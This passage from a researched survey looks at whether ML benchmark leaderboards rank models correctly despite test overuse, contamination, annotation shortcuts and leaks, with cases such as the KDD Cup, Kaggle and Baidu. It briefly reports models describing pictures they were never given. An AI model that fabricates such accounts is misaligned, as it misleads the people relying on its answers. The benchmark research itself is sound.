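The attack on public leaderboards described earlier combines random answers, but real contestants submit trained models, which resemble one another. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% expected for models of the same accuracy with independent errors. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, this implies a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. With that correlation, the top scorer among many equally good models gains over a third less from luck than it would if errors were independent.

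Similarity between models also improves the statistical guarantees. With 50,000 test images, the standard bound guarantees with 95% probability that the measured scores of about 257,000 models of average accuracy, all fixed in advance, are all within one percentage point of their true values. Accounting for similarity raises the number of models covered about fourfold. When developers adapt their models to earlier scores, Mania and colleagues can prove a better bound only by assuming that all the models a developer might have tried would also have been similar.

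Similarity between models is less reassuring about artefacts, because models that fail on the same images may also be using the same cues. Their ranking could then stay stable on every test that contains those cues.

A second explanation, from Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, is that many benchmarks have many classes. The attack flips the answers on low-scoring answer sheets, which works on a yes/no test. With 1,000 classes, knowing that one answer is wrong leaves 999 possibilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kaggle's archive includes contests with only two classes, such as telling dogs from cats.

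Developers may also ignore most of the feedback they receive. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may unintentionally follow something like the Ladder's rule, which counts only clear improvements, because they build on methods that set new records and forget the rest. Recht and colleagues could not determine from their data which explanation matters most, and Mania and colleagues expect that several apply together.

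### Tuning on the test deliberately

None of these studies could observe how developers had used the test. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned hyperparameters on the test set and measured the effect. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how large a step the model takes after each batch of examples. The standard textbook advice is to choose them using separate validation data, but some developers use the same data they report results on. The developers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, for example, kept whichever saved version did best on the public part of a benchmark and then reported its score there.

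Fregonara and colleagues compared eight model designs on five benchmarks. MNIST-1D is a simplified version of MNIST for controlled experiments, and CIFAR-10 is a well-known image test. The other three are yes-or-no language tasks, which involve judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). On each benchmark, the researchers trained each design with 30 randomly chosen sets of hyperparameters. They then picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and recorded the difference between the two models' test scores. They repeated this 30 times with freshly drawn data, for a total of 36,000 trained models.

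Choosing settings by their test scores raised the average score for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark, by between 0.08 and 2.81 points. The gains were largest when there was the least data. In 35 of the 40 combinations, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs showed no gain, almost always because both selection methods had picked the same settings.

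| Benchmark | Examples available | Average inflation (points) | Designs that overtake a rival if only they are tuned on the test | Designs that overtake a rival if all are |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D | 4,000 | 1.1 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 1.3 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.6 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

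The last two columns contain the main result. If only one developer tunes on the test, 18 of the 40 entries overtake a better rival. If every developer tunes on it, only two entries overtake a better rival, and in both cases the two designs were already too close to separate. The best design stayed first on all five benchmarks. Tuning on the test inflated every score by a similar amount, so the order barely changed.

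These rankings average over 30 runs, while a real leaderboard usually reflects only one. Within a single run, tuning every design on the test set reordered between 1 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of designs on average, depending on the benchmark. Two runs tuned without the test set differed more, ordering 2.5 to 7.2 pairs differently. For a single set of results, ordinary randomness is therefore a bigger concern than test tuning that everyone does equally.

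Fregonara and colleagues point out that random search is a weak way to overfit, because it chooses settings without using earlier scores. They also gave every design the same 30 attempts. Real developers can learn from each score, and some can make far more attempts than others. The largest language model in the experiment had 142 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

A study of drug-discovery leaderboards shows what can happen when only one entrant tunes on the test data. The Therapeutics Data Commons ranks models on 22 ADMET tasks, which involve predicting how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. The test answers are public. Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, built one set of models using only the training data to choose features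 and hyperparameters. They built a second set of the same type, but used the test data to make those choices.

Models tuned without the test set reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards, while test-tuned models reached the top three on 10 and came first on five. Test tuning moved the entry from tenth place to first on the leaderboard for predicting whether a compound causes mutations, and from sixteenth to second on the one for drug-induced liver injury. On some leaderboards, test tuning did not improve the entry's rank. For example, the entry for predicting how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream stayed in 21st place.

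The search was also stronger than the one by Fregonara and colleagues. The researchers added groups of features step by step and used an optimiser that learned from earlier scores, which may be why some of the jumps were so large. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if all the other entrants had done the same.

Koleiev and colleagues also found real entries whose training or tuning data included test molecules. Two were by the same developer, who had made a programming error that let test molecules into the tuning data. After correction, one fell from first to third on its leaderboard and the other from second to eighth. A third model, MiniMol, held seven first places. Its makers had tried to remove the test molecules from its training data by matching their written formulas, but missed those written in a slightly different form. The audit did not measure how much MiniMol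 gained from the leak.

Still, test tuning does not seem to explain most of the success at the top. Two MapLight models reached the top three on 17 and 15 leaderboards, more than the deliberately overfitted models did. Both use the same features for every task, which would be odd if their developers were fitting each test separately, and both mostly reproduced their published results. The lead author is affiliated with Receptor.AI, which has competing models, but the experiment with honest and test-tuned versions relies only on the team's own work.

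The audit and the controlled experiment both show that one developer tuning to the test can change a ranking, especially on a small test, while equal tuning by everyone mostly raises all the scores. How much tuning distorts a real leaderboard therefore depends on how unequally developers do it, which outsiders can rarely see.

### Language models and leaked questions

The image studies compared models trained mostly on a standard training set, and the test could influence those models only through their scores on it. Language-model developers choose their own training data, much of it from the web, where test questions and answers may also appear. A model can then memorise the answers even if its developer never tunes it on the test.

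The best-known early check used GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same style and similar difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised it.

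The inflation here was uneven, unlike the almost uniform drops on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A model that loses 8 points can fall behind an uncontaminated model that had scored a few points lower, so contamination can change rankings as well as scores. But the models with the largest drops were not at the top, which is evidence against the idea that the leaderboard had ranked the most contaminated models first. All the models could also still solve many unseen problems. The results are more than two years old, and leading models have since come close to perfect scores on problems of this kind, so these results provide little evidence about current models on harder tests.

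A model with hardly any general ability can score high on a public test by memorising it. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on test questions from HELM Lite, a public set of language-model tests. It then scored high on questions from medical exams and elementary science. The result is not evidence of how many developers train models on test questions.

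### Do benchmarks get the ranking right?

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Ladder, the Kaggle study and the study of model similarity, argues that people should judge a benchmark mainly by its ranking. He claims that benchmarks can rank models correctly even when their scores mean little outside the test. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks they are broken but fixable.

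The rebuilt tests support this only in part, because they repeat the original collection method and any artefacts it produced. ImageNet appears to have at least one. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt tried to recreate ImageNet by searching a huge web collection for suitable captions, without anyone choosing the pictures by looking at them. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the result. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to a preference for stereotypical examples among people who select pictures by eye, which makes ImageNet unusually uniform. Recht and colleagues also had people select the pictures by eye, so their new test would have kept this bias.

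For a more demanding check, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. It has 1,000 classes, none of them in ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. The pictures come from a general crawl of the web instead of Flickr, and software chose them by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions of the classes. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. The two datasets look so different that a network trained to tell which one a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

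They then took nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, and trained each from scratch on the new data. To avoid biasing the results towards the familiar order, they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every design the same budget. Accuracy was much lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs finished in exactly the same order. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the relative gains across all nine had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

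This is the best evidence here against the claim that a leaderboard misdirects development. If the researchers who spent years building networks to do well on ImageNet had mainly been adapting their designs to its particular classes, photos or annotators, the designs should have lost much of their advantage on data that shared none of these. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that the field would probably have made similar progress with a quite different benchmark.

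However, they chose designs that had become popular and influential. A trick that worked only on ImageNet would have been less likely to spread, so the nine designs may rely on such tricks less than others that the leaderboard rewarded. Some of the nine also have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, and Salaudeen and Hardt note that chance variation in training can affect comparisons between them. The matching order is therefore weak evidence about the top of a leaderboard when scores are close, because a small artefact could decide which model ranks first.

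The ImageNot comparison also tests designs rather than trained models. Each network learned from scratch on the new dataset and could pick up any cues it contained. Models trained on ImageNet often rely on the background of a picture, and ImageNot's web photos probably offer similar cues. For example, a network that had only learned to recognise baseball fields might do well on ImageNot's "batter" class. If the better designs are better at learning every kind of regularity, useful or not, they would lead on both datasets even if much of their advantage came from such cues. Finding out how much does would require testing which networks still recognise a batter against a different background.

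## Evidence from tests that remove the shortcut

A cue-free test is a version of a test with a known artefact removed or reversed. A simple example is showing a network a batter against an unusual background. Researchers also use partial-input baselines, which hide part of every item. They also sort items by whether a very simple program can answer them from surface features, such as which words occur, and then check whether more capable models succeed on the same items.

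Most of the classic studies date from 2016 to 2019 and were designed to show that a test was flawed. Only some compare enough models to show whether the highest-ranked ones use shortcuts more than the rest.

### Answering half a question

SNLI, a language benchmark from 2015, is the best-known case. Its makers showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A model reads the caption and one of these sentences, and must classify the sentence as one of the three kinds. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues hid the captions from a simple text classifier. It still got 67% of the items right, about twice the 34% it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with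 more varied texts, the figures were 54% and 35%. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Adam Poliak and colleagues found similar giveaways in six of ten such datasets.

Visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture, had the same problem. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) point out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" in the original VQA dataset. Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time, because the people who wrote the questions could see the pictures and mostly asked about things that were there. A model given only the questions scored 48% overall, while the best model given the pictures as well scored 60%.

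The better model may have used the picture even on items where it could have guessed the answer, so it didn't necessarily earn 48 of its 60 points by guessing.

### How writing habits become cues

Gururangan and colleagues traced the cues in SNLI to habits that helped crowdworkers write sentences quickly. Workers often made a sentence false by using "nobody" or "no", or by saying the people in the photo were sleeping. They made a sentence true by replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". They often wrote a sentence that might be true by adding a reason or a purpose, which made it longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample answers mentioned animals outdoors and puppies running to catch a stick.

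In 2021 Matt Gardner and colleagues worked out how such habits affect a whole dataset. They call a task a competency problem if no single word should carry any information about the label, because a suitable context could always change the answer. With two equally common labels, every word should then occur equally often with each. They model an annotator as someone who thinks up examples fairly but discards some of those that combine a certain word with a certain label. Suppose annotators discard a share r of their true sentences that contain "not", but keep all their false ones. The share of "not" sentences that are false is then

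1/(2 − r),

which is 55.6% if r is one fifth. To distinguish such a habit from chance, Gardner and colleagues use an ordinary significance test. If the word occurs in n sentences and a share p̂ of them are false, the test statistic is

z = 2√n (p̂ − ½).

With 100 sentences, z is about 1.1, which could easily be luck, but with 10,000 it is about 11. A preference too slight to notice in a pilot study becomes a dependable cue in a large dataset, so collecting more data in the same way makes the problem worse.

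However, it is a strong assumption that no word should be informative. Gururangan and colleagues note that "animal" does follow from "dog", so a model that has learned this has learned something about inference. They also warn against just deleting the easy items. Removing every false sentence that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in true and possibly true sentences, making it a cue for those instead.

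Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* that Gardner's test also considers only one feature at a time. They trained simple classifiers on combinations of words, word pairs and readability measures from 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. On nine of the benchmarks, the classifiers agreed with the right answers clearly more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.2 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was above 0.6 on one benchmark about spatial inference and one about corporate lobbying.

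Having a language model write the items doesn't solve the problem, because language models also write in predictable ways. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on the crowdworkers' sentences in SNLI scored 72% on other SNLI items and 88% on items written by GPT-4. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten options per question instead of four, with the extra options generated by GPT-4 Turbo. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%.

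Templates can create even more obvious shortcuts. Some multimodal tests include unanswerable questions to see whether a model will decline to answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that on two parts of one such test, a classifier that read only the question text could separate answerable from unanswerable items almost perfectly. The test's makers had created the unanswerable items by deleting options or inserting standard wording.

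### Taking the cue away

Models that train on MultiNLI can learn that a sentence usually follows from a text if all its words appear there. MultiNLI's training set has 2,158 examples that fit this rule and only 261 that contradict it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test of whether models use the rule. The rule gives the right answer for half of the test's items and the wrong answer for the other half. For example, it wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".

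McCoy and colleagues tested four models with good scores on MultiNLI. All four were nearly perfect on items where the rule worked, but mostly scored below 10% where it failed. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the difficulty of these items alone can't explain the low scores. Adding similar examples to the training data reduced the errors, which suggests that the training set was at least partly responsible.

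The argument reasoning comprehension task gives a claim, a reason and two possible background assumptions, and asks which assumption makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all of them do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, concluded that nobody could solve it just by looking at which words occur. Google's language model BERT later reached 77% on it, only three points below untrained people.

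Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, suspected that BERT's high score on a test of argument comprehension came from a shortcut. In 64% of the items, "not" appeared in just one of the two assumptions offered as answers, and choosing that assumption was right 61% of the time. When BERT saw only the assumptions, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim reversed, which swapped the right and wrong assumptions. Each word now occurred equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance.

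Goyal and colleagues similarly weakened the cues in visual question answering by asking crowdworkers to find, for each question and picture, a similar picture with a different answer. A model that ignores the pictures must get one of the two wrong. The crowdworkers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, so some cues survived. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made a harsher test by dividing the original data so that the common answers differed between training and test. For instance, the most common sport might be tennis in training and skiing in the test. They retrained each model on the new training set, so a model that learned the common answers there was at a disadvantage in the test.

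| Model | Original test (%) | Paired pictures (%) | Changed answer habits (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 20.2 |
| Basic model with picture | 54.4 | 47.6 | 23.5 |
| Neural Module Networks | 54.8 | not tested | 29.6 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 55.9 | not tested | 26.9 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention | 57.1 | 50.3 | not tested |
| Compact Bilinear Pooling | 60.4 to 61.0 | 54.2 | 34.4 |

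On the paired pictures, every model lost between 6.1 and 6.8 points, and the ranking stayed the same. When the common answers changed, the models lost 25 to 31 points. Neural Module Networks overtook Stacked Attention Networks, which had been one point ahead, but the best model on the original test still ranked first.

### Do the highest-ranked models use shortcuts most?

The competing models all relied on the shortcut to about the same extent on the original visual questions, so weakening it with paired pictures lowered their scores but did not change their ranking.

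The argument task is the clearest example of a ranking that rewarded shortcuts. BERT's median score of 71% only matched the average of an earlier contest winner, but its best run was far ahead of two simpler models, which never reached 60%. On the cue-free version, all the models that Niven and Kao tried performed at chance, so BERT's lead over the simpler models came from finding cues better. Even when given only the assumptions, BERT's best run beat the simpler models' best by more than ten points. BERT also relied less than they did on the obvious word "not" and used subtler patterns instead. But the dataset was small, with 1,210 training items, and no model of the time could do the task, so a leaderboard could only rank models by something other than the intended skill.

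On SNLI and MultiNLI, where models had some real skill, the better models gained mostly on the items without obvious cues. Gururangan and colleagues tested three leading models on two groups of items: easy ones, which a classifier had labeled correctly without seeing the premise, and hard ones, which it had gotten wrong. On SNLI, the best model beat the weakest by 1.0 points on the easy items and 3.3 on the hard ones. On one of MultiNLI's test sets, it led by 2.3 and 8.3 points. The ranking of the three models stayed the same on the hard items. The cues clearly weren't the main source of the best model's lead, but this doesn't prove that it used them less, because the easy items left less room for improvement.

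Results on HANS are similar but less consistent. BERT, the state-of-the-art model for MultiNLI, did noticeably better than the other three models on two of the three kinds of misleading item, though still far below chance. On the third kind, a model that used sentence structure did slightly better than BERT.

Models with similar standard scores can also differ widely in shortcut use. In a 2020 follow-up with Junghyun Min, McCoy and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, varying only the random elements of training. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on HANS items that swapped the subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. A developer who kept the copy with the best MultiNLI score would have chosen almost at random with respect to this shortcut.

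In 2020, Kai Xiao and colleagues tested image models on ImageNet pictures whose objects and backgrounds they had separated and recombined. Models could often identify the class from the background alone. When the researchers chose the most misleading backgrounds, models misclassified up to 87.5% of pictures even though they could recognise the object on its own. But more accurate models tended to depend less on backgrounds, which makes it less likely that the better ImageNet designs owed their lead to background cues.

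Zhiheng Li and colleagues later found that image models had learned to use a Chinese watermark as a shortcut for recognizing cartons, because many of ImageNet's carton pictures have one. When the researchers added the watermark to other pictures, nearly every modern model they tested did worse, including large models that had not trained mainly on ImageNet. But cartons are only one of 1,000 classes, so even a model that used the watermark on every carton could gain at most a tenth of a point on the standard test used for the leaderboard.

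Studies that test models on data from new sources cover many more models. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared models' accuracy on ordinary test data with their accuracy on pictures from different places, cameras and collections. Across a wide range of models, the two usually rose together in a nearly straight line. If the leading models had gained their accuracy mainly from cues that failed on the new data, the line should have flattened or turned down. The relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from different hospitals. New data may also preserve a shortcut, so a straight line is weaker evidence about shortcuts than a test that removes them.

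Damien Teney and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary accuracy and accuracy on new data can even move in opposite directions on real data, including the tissue slides. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because those studies compared models trained in similar ways and often chosen for their ordinary accuracy. When Teney and colleagues trained models to use different features, some with lower ordinary accuracy did better on new data. A leaderboard based on ordinary accuracy would rank those models below others that do worse on new data. These cases show that selection for shortcuts is possible, while Miller's results suggest that it has not been usual among the image models that people actually build.

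### Language models that see only the options

Current language models can often answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options. GPT-5 got 56% right on ARC, a set of school science questions, where random guessing gives about 25%. The models' written reasoning suggests that many of these successes came from working out what the question must have been, rather than from simple shortcuts. On ARC, the inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model's answer was right, compared with 9% when it was wrong.

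Some questions also contained real giveaways. One asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and a model chose the car engine because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this shortcut no longer worked. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, although these traces passed three standard checks.

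Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, counted an item as having a shortcut only if models could answer it from the options alone, without guessing the right question. They tested ten models on 12 benchmarks, with and without the items flagged as having shortcuts. Removing those items changed no model's score by more than half a point, and the ranking stayed the same. When the models could see the question, they were about equally accurate on flagged and unflagged items, so they didn't seem to benefit much from the shortcuts.

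Removing badly written items changed the rankings more. When Balepur and colleagues removed every item that broke two or more rules of good question writing, GPT-5 lost first place to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. In all these comparisons, language models flagged the items. The best model at flagging shortcuts agreed with human judges 82% of the time.

Chandak and colleagues found larger changes in rank when they removed the options and had models write their own answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores fell by more than 20 points. Several open models dropped in the ranking, and some small commercial ones, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose. However, writing an answer is a different task from choosing one. The options give away some answers, but they also let a model legitimately use its knowledge, for instance to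 rule out wrong answers. Models may differ in how well they write answers, exploit giveaways and use the options legitimately, so the new ranking can't show how many of the old places depended on shortcuts.

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for shortcut use more directly by comparing 44 models' accuracy on items that their simple classifiers had answered correctly with accuracy on the rest. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the predictable items, while those from Google and Cohere showed little sign of a difference. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive, because predictable items might simply be easier and several developers had only two models in the study. If the differences between companies hold up, they could still affect rank, because models would rely on the shortcut to different degrees.

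### Visual tests without the pictures

Models can still answer many questions in the newest visual benchmarks without seeing the pictures. For *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) collected 23,250 items from 18 popular visual benchmarks and had five models answer them without the pictures. The models averaged 67% correct on AI2D, a test about science diagrams. The researchers removed 41% of all the items because the models could usually answer them without the pictures. They then removed faulty items and items that almost every model got right, leaving 7,262.

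The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points on the remaining items, but the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the full and reduced tests. The top three models kept their places, while GPT-5 fell from fifth to eighth and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18th to 22nd. The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost 12 points, and Claude Haiku lost 28. Removing items that nearly every model gets right lowers strong models' scores less. For example, if half of a test's items are that easy, removing them lowers a score of 90% to 80%, and a score of 60% to 20%. Gemini's smaller loss therefore doesn't show that it relied least on shortcuts, and the study doesn't show how much any one model depended on the text.

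*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well each model did on visual benchmarks without the pictures. Four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal scores on six benchmarks, often while describing pictures they had not been given. The researchers then removed from three of the benchmarks every item that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture.

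| Benchmark and model | With pictures (%) | Without pictures (%) | Cleaned test, with pictures (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 72.8 |
| MMMU-Pro: GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| MedXpertQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| MedXpertQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA: GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
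| MicroVQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA: GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on every benchmark when given the pictures and last without them. This is the opposite of what would be expected if these leaderboards favoured the model that relied least on the pictures. But this is only one model, and it might have scored lower without pictures partly because it more often detected that they were missing.

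The second- and third-place models swapped positions on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. They were only one or two points apart on the cleaned tests, which had 428 and 514 items left, so their new order could easily be due to chance. The change on MMMU-Pro is more striking, because GPT-5.1 had led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points before losing its lead.

However, the cleaned tests keep only items that all three models got wrong without the picture, so the text of many items probably points to a wrong answer. This makes the tests more like one with reversed cues than one without cues. On the cleaned MicroVQA, which has up to five options per question, all the models scored near the 20% they would get by guessing, so the ranking means very little.

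Models can answer some picture questions without the pictures because they know the subject, which is not a flaw in the test. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), researchers trained a model on the text of some of a test's questions, without the pictures, and checked whether it improved on the rest. The model gained 18 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding built from question templates, which suggests that the templates contain patterns a model can learn. Training helped little on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, even though GPT-4o could answer 52% of the multiple-choice questions without pictures. Knowledge of the subject probably explains much of GPT-4o's score, though some answers could also have leaked.

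The same ambiguity affects *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions. Commercial models averaged 51% without the visual material, about twice the score expected from guessing, and the researchers attribute this to ordinary exam technique. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), many of the scores that persisted without pictures came from a model simply giving the same common answer every time.

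Test makers can prevent most of this shortcut use. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) asks questions about pictures, such as whether a rower passed in front of another boat. A model scored 54% with the pictures and 7% without them, and several of its correct answers without pictures were evidently lucky guesses.

The newer studies mostly show the same pattern as the older ones. Removing shortcuts can lower scores a great deal, but it usually leaves the top of the ranking in place and reorders models that were already close. These studies mainly cover general-purpose models, whose developers want them to do well on many tests. A model built for a single test can behave very differently. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat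 every leading multimodal model they compared it with, so it would have ranked first on a leaderboard for that test. It also beat the average radiologist by more than 10 points.

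## Case histories from data contests, ImageNet and coding benchmarks

The experiments so far show that a flawed test can rank models wrongly, but few of them found a real developer who gained a place that way. Case histories can provide such examples, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people usually write up a contest or benchmark only after something has gone wrong. Kaggle's archive is a better guide to frequency. Most of its contests showed little or no overfitting, though the archive would not reveal a leak that helped contestants equally on the public and private items.

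### A patient number that predicted cancer

The 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest organised that year by Siemens, was about finding breast cancer in mammograms. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Siemens's software had picked out suspicious spots in the images and described each one by 117 numbers. Contestants had to rank the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous and, in a separate task, list as many patients as possible who were certainly healthy. A single patient with cancer on that list disqualified the entry.

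In *Breast Cancer Identification* (2008), Perlich, Melville and colleagues describe how they won both tasks after noticing that patients' ID numbers predicted the diagnosis.

| Patient number | Patients in training data | Share with cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The test data followed the same pattern. About 970 of the test patients had ID numbers in the highest range, so the team could be fairly confident that all were healthy. It submitted a list of 1,020 patients. Without the ID numbers, the team's models typically put a patient with cancer among the first 200 or so on the list. Perlich and colleagues call the leak essential to their result on this task and say it explains their huge lead over the next-best entry.

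The leak mattered less for ranking the spots. In the team's trials, adding the ID number raised the score from 0.0834 to 0.0882. In the contest, the team scored 0.0933 and the runner-up 0.089, according to *Medical Data Mining*, a longer account by the same team (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009). The gain from the leak was about as large as the winning margin, so the leak may have decided first place here too. But the gain and the margin were measured on different test data, and the runner-up may also have used the ID numbers.

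The organisers later explained that they had combined records from different periods to get more cancer cases. The team kept its win and presented the discovery as a normal part of good data analysis. Deleting the ID numbers would not have fixed the data, because a simple model could often predict which number range a patient belonged to using only the 117 measurements of harmless spots. Perlich and colleagues therefore suspect that every contestant's model benefited a little without anyone knowing. If so, the leak inflated all the scores but changed the ranking mainly by helping the team that noticed it.

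The same team won another contest in 2008, on predicting which patients had caught pneumonia in hospital. The organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes from the patients' records, so a record left with no diagnosis was likely to belong to a pneumonia patient. Models were scored on the chance that they would rate a random patient with pneumonia as more likely to have it than a random patient without it. Rosset and colleagues estimate that a model using only this leak would have scored 0.84, above the runner-up's 0.83. They won with 0.88. Their automatic method reached the same score when they gave it no information about the leak, so a developer can win through a shortcut without knowing that it exists.

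### Stolen answers on Kaggle

In one Kaggle contest, entrants predicted how quickly people would adopt animals listed on PetFinder.my, a Malaysian website. A team called BestPetting won $10,000 with a score of 0.912 out of 1. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team had obtained answers to the test, probably by collecting them from Kaggle or PetFinder.my. It hid them in its code behind ordinary-looking function names and used only some of them to keep the score believable. Without them, the entry would have scored about 0.43 and finished around 100th.

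Kaggle usually decides the winner on a private part of the test, but this did not protect against a team that had the private answers. Nine months after the contest closed, Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth, discovered the fraud while helping PetFinder.my put the winning models to use. Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, whom it considered mainly responsible.

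Pleskov apologised and said he had cheated for Kaggle's ranking points, not the money. A high Kaggle rank could also be valuable outside the site. Pleskov's employer, the software company H2O.ai, advertised that it employed top-ranked contestants, and it parted with him after the scandal. The case shows that cheating changed the ranking and that the cheating was motivated by a desire for rank. It also suggests that some frauds go unnoticed, since this one was discovered only when someone tried to use the model.

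### Baidu's extra ImageNet submissions

By early 2015, several companies were competing closely on the ImageNet challenge. Baidu claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft (The Register, 2015). The test answers were secret, and researchers could submit to the scoring server only twice a week. When ImageNet (2015) first announced that an unnamed group had got around this limit, it noted that new results often attracted attention from industry and the popular press.

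A second notice from ImageNet (2015) named Baidu, where a team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the rule allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of them in five days in March. The organisers said the extra submissions could let a team pick the luckiest of many similar versions and use test scores to decide what to work on next.

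The first advantage can be estimated from the size of the test. With 100,000 pictures, an error rate of 4.58% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good versions with independent errors would on average look 0.18 points better than it really was, and the best of 48 would look 0.15 points better, so the forbidden submissions added very little luck to what the rules already allowed. Baidu's versions were probably much alike, which would make both figures smaller. Baidu led Google by 0.22 points, so lucky versions probably don't explain the whole lead.

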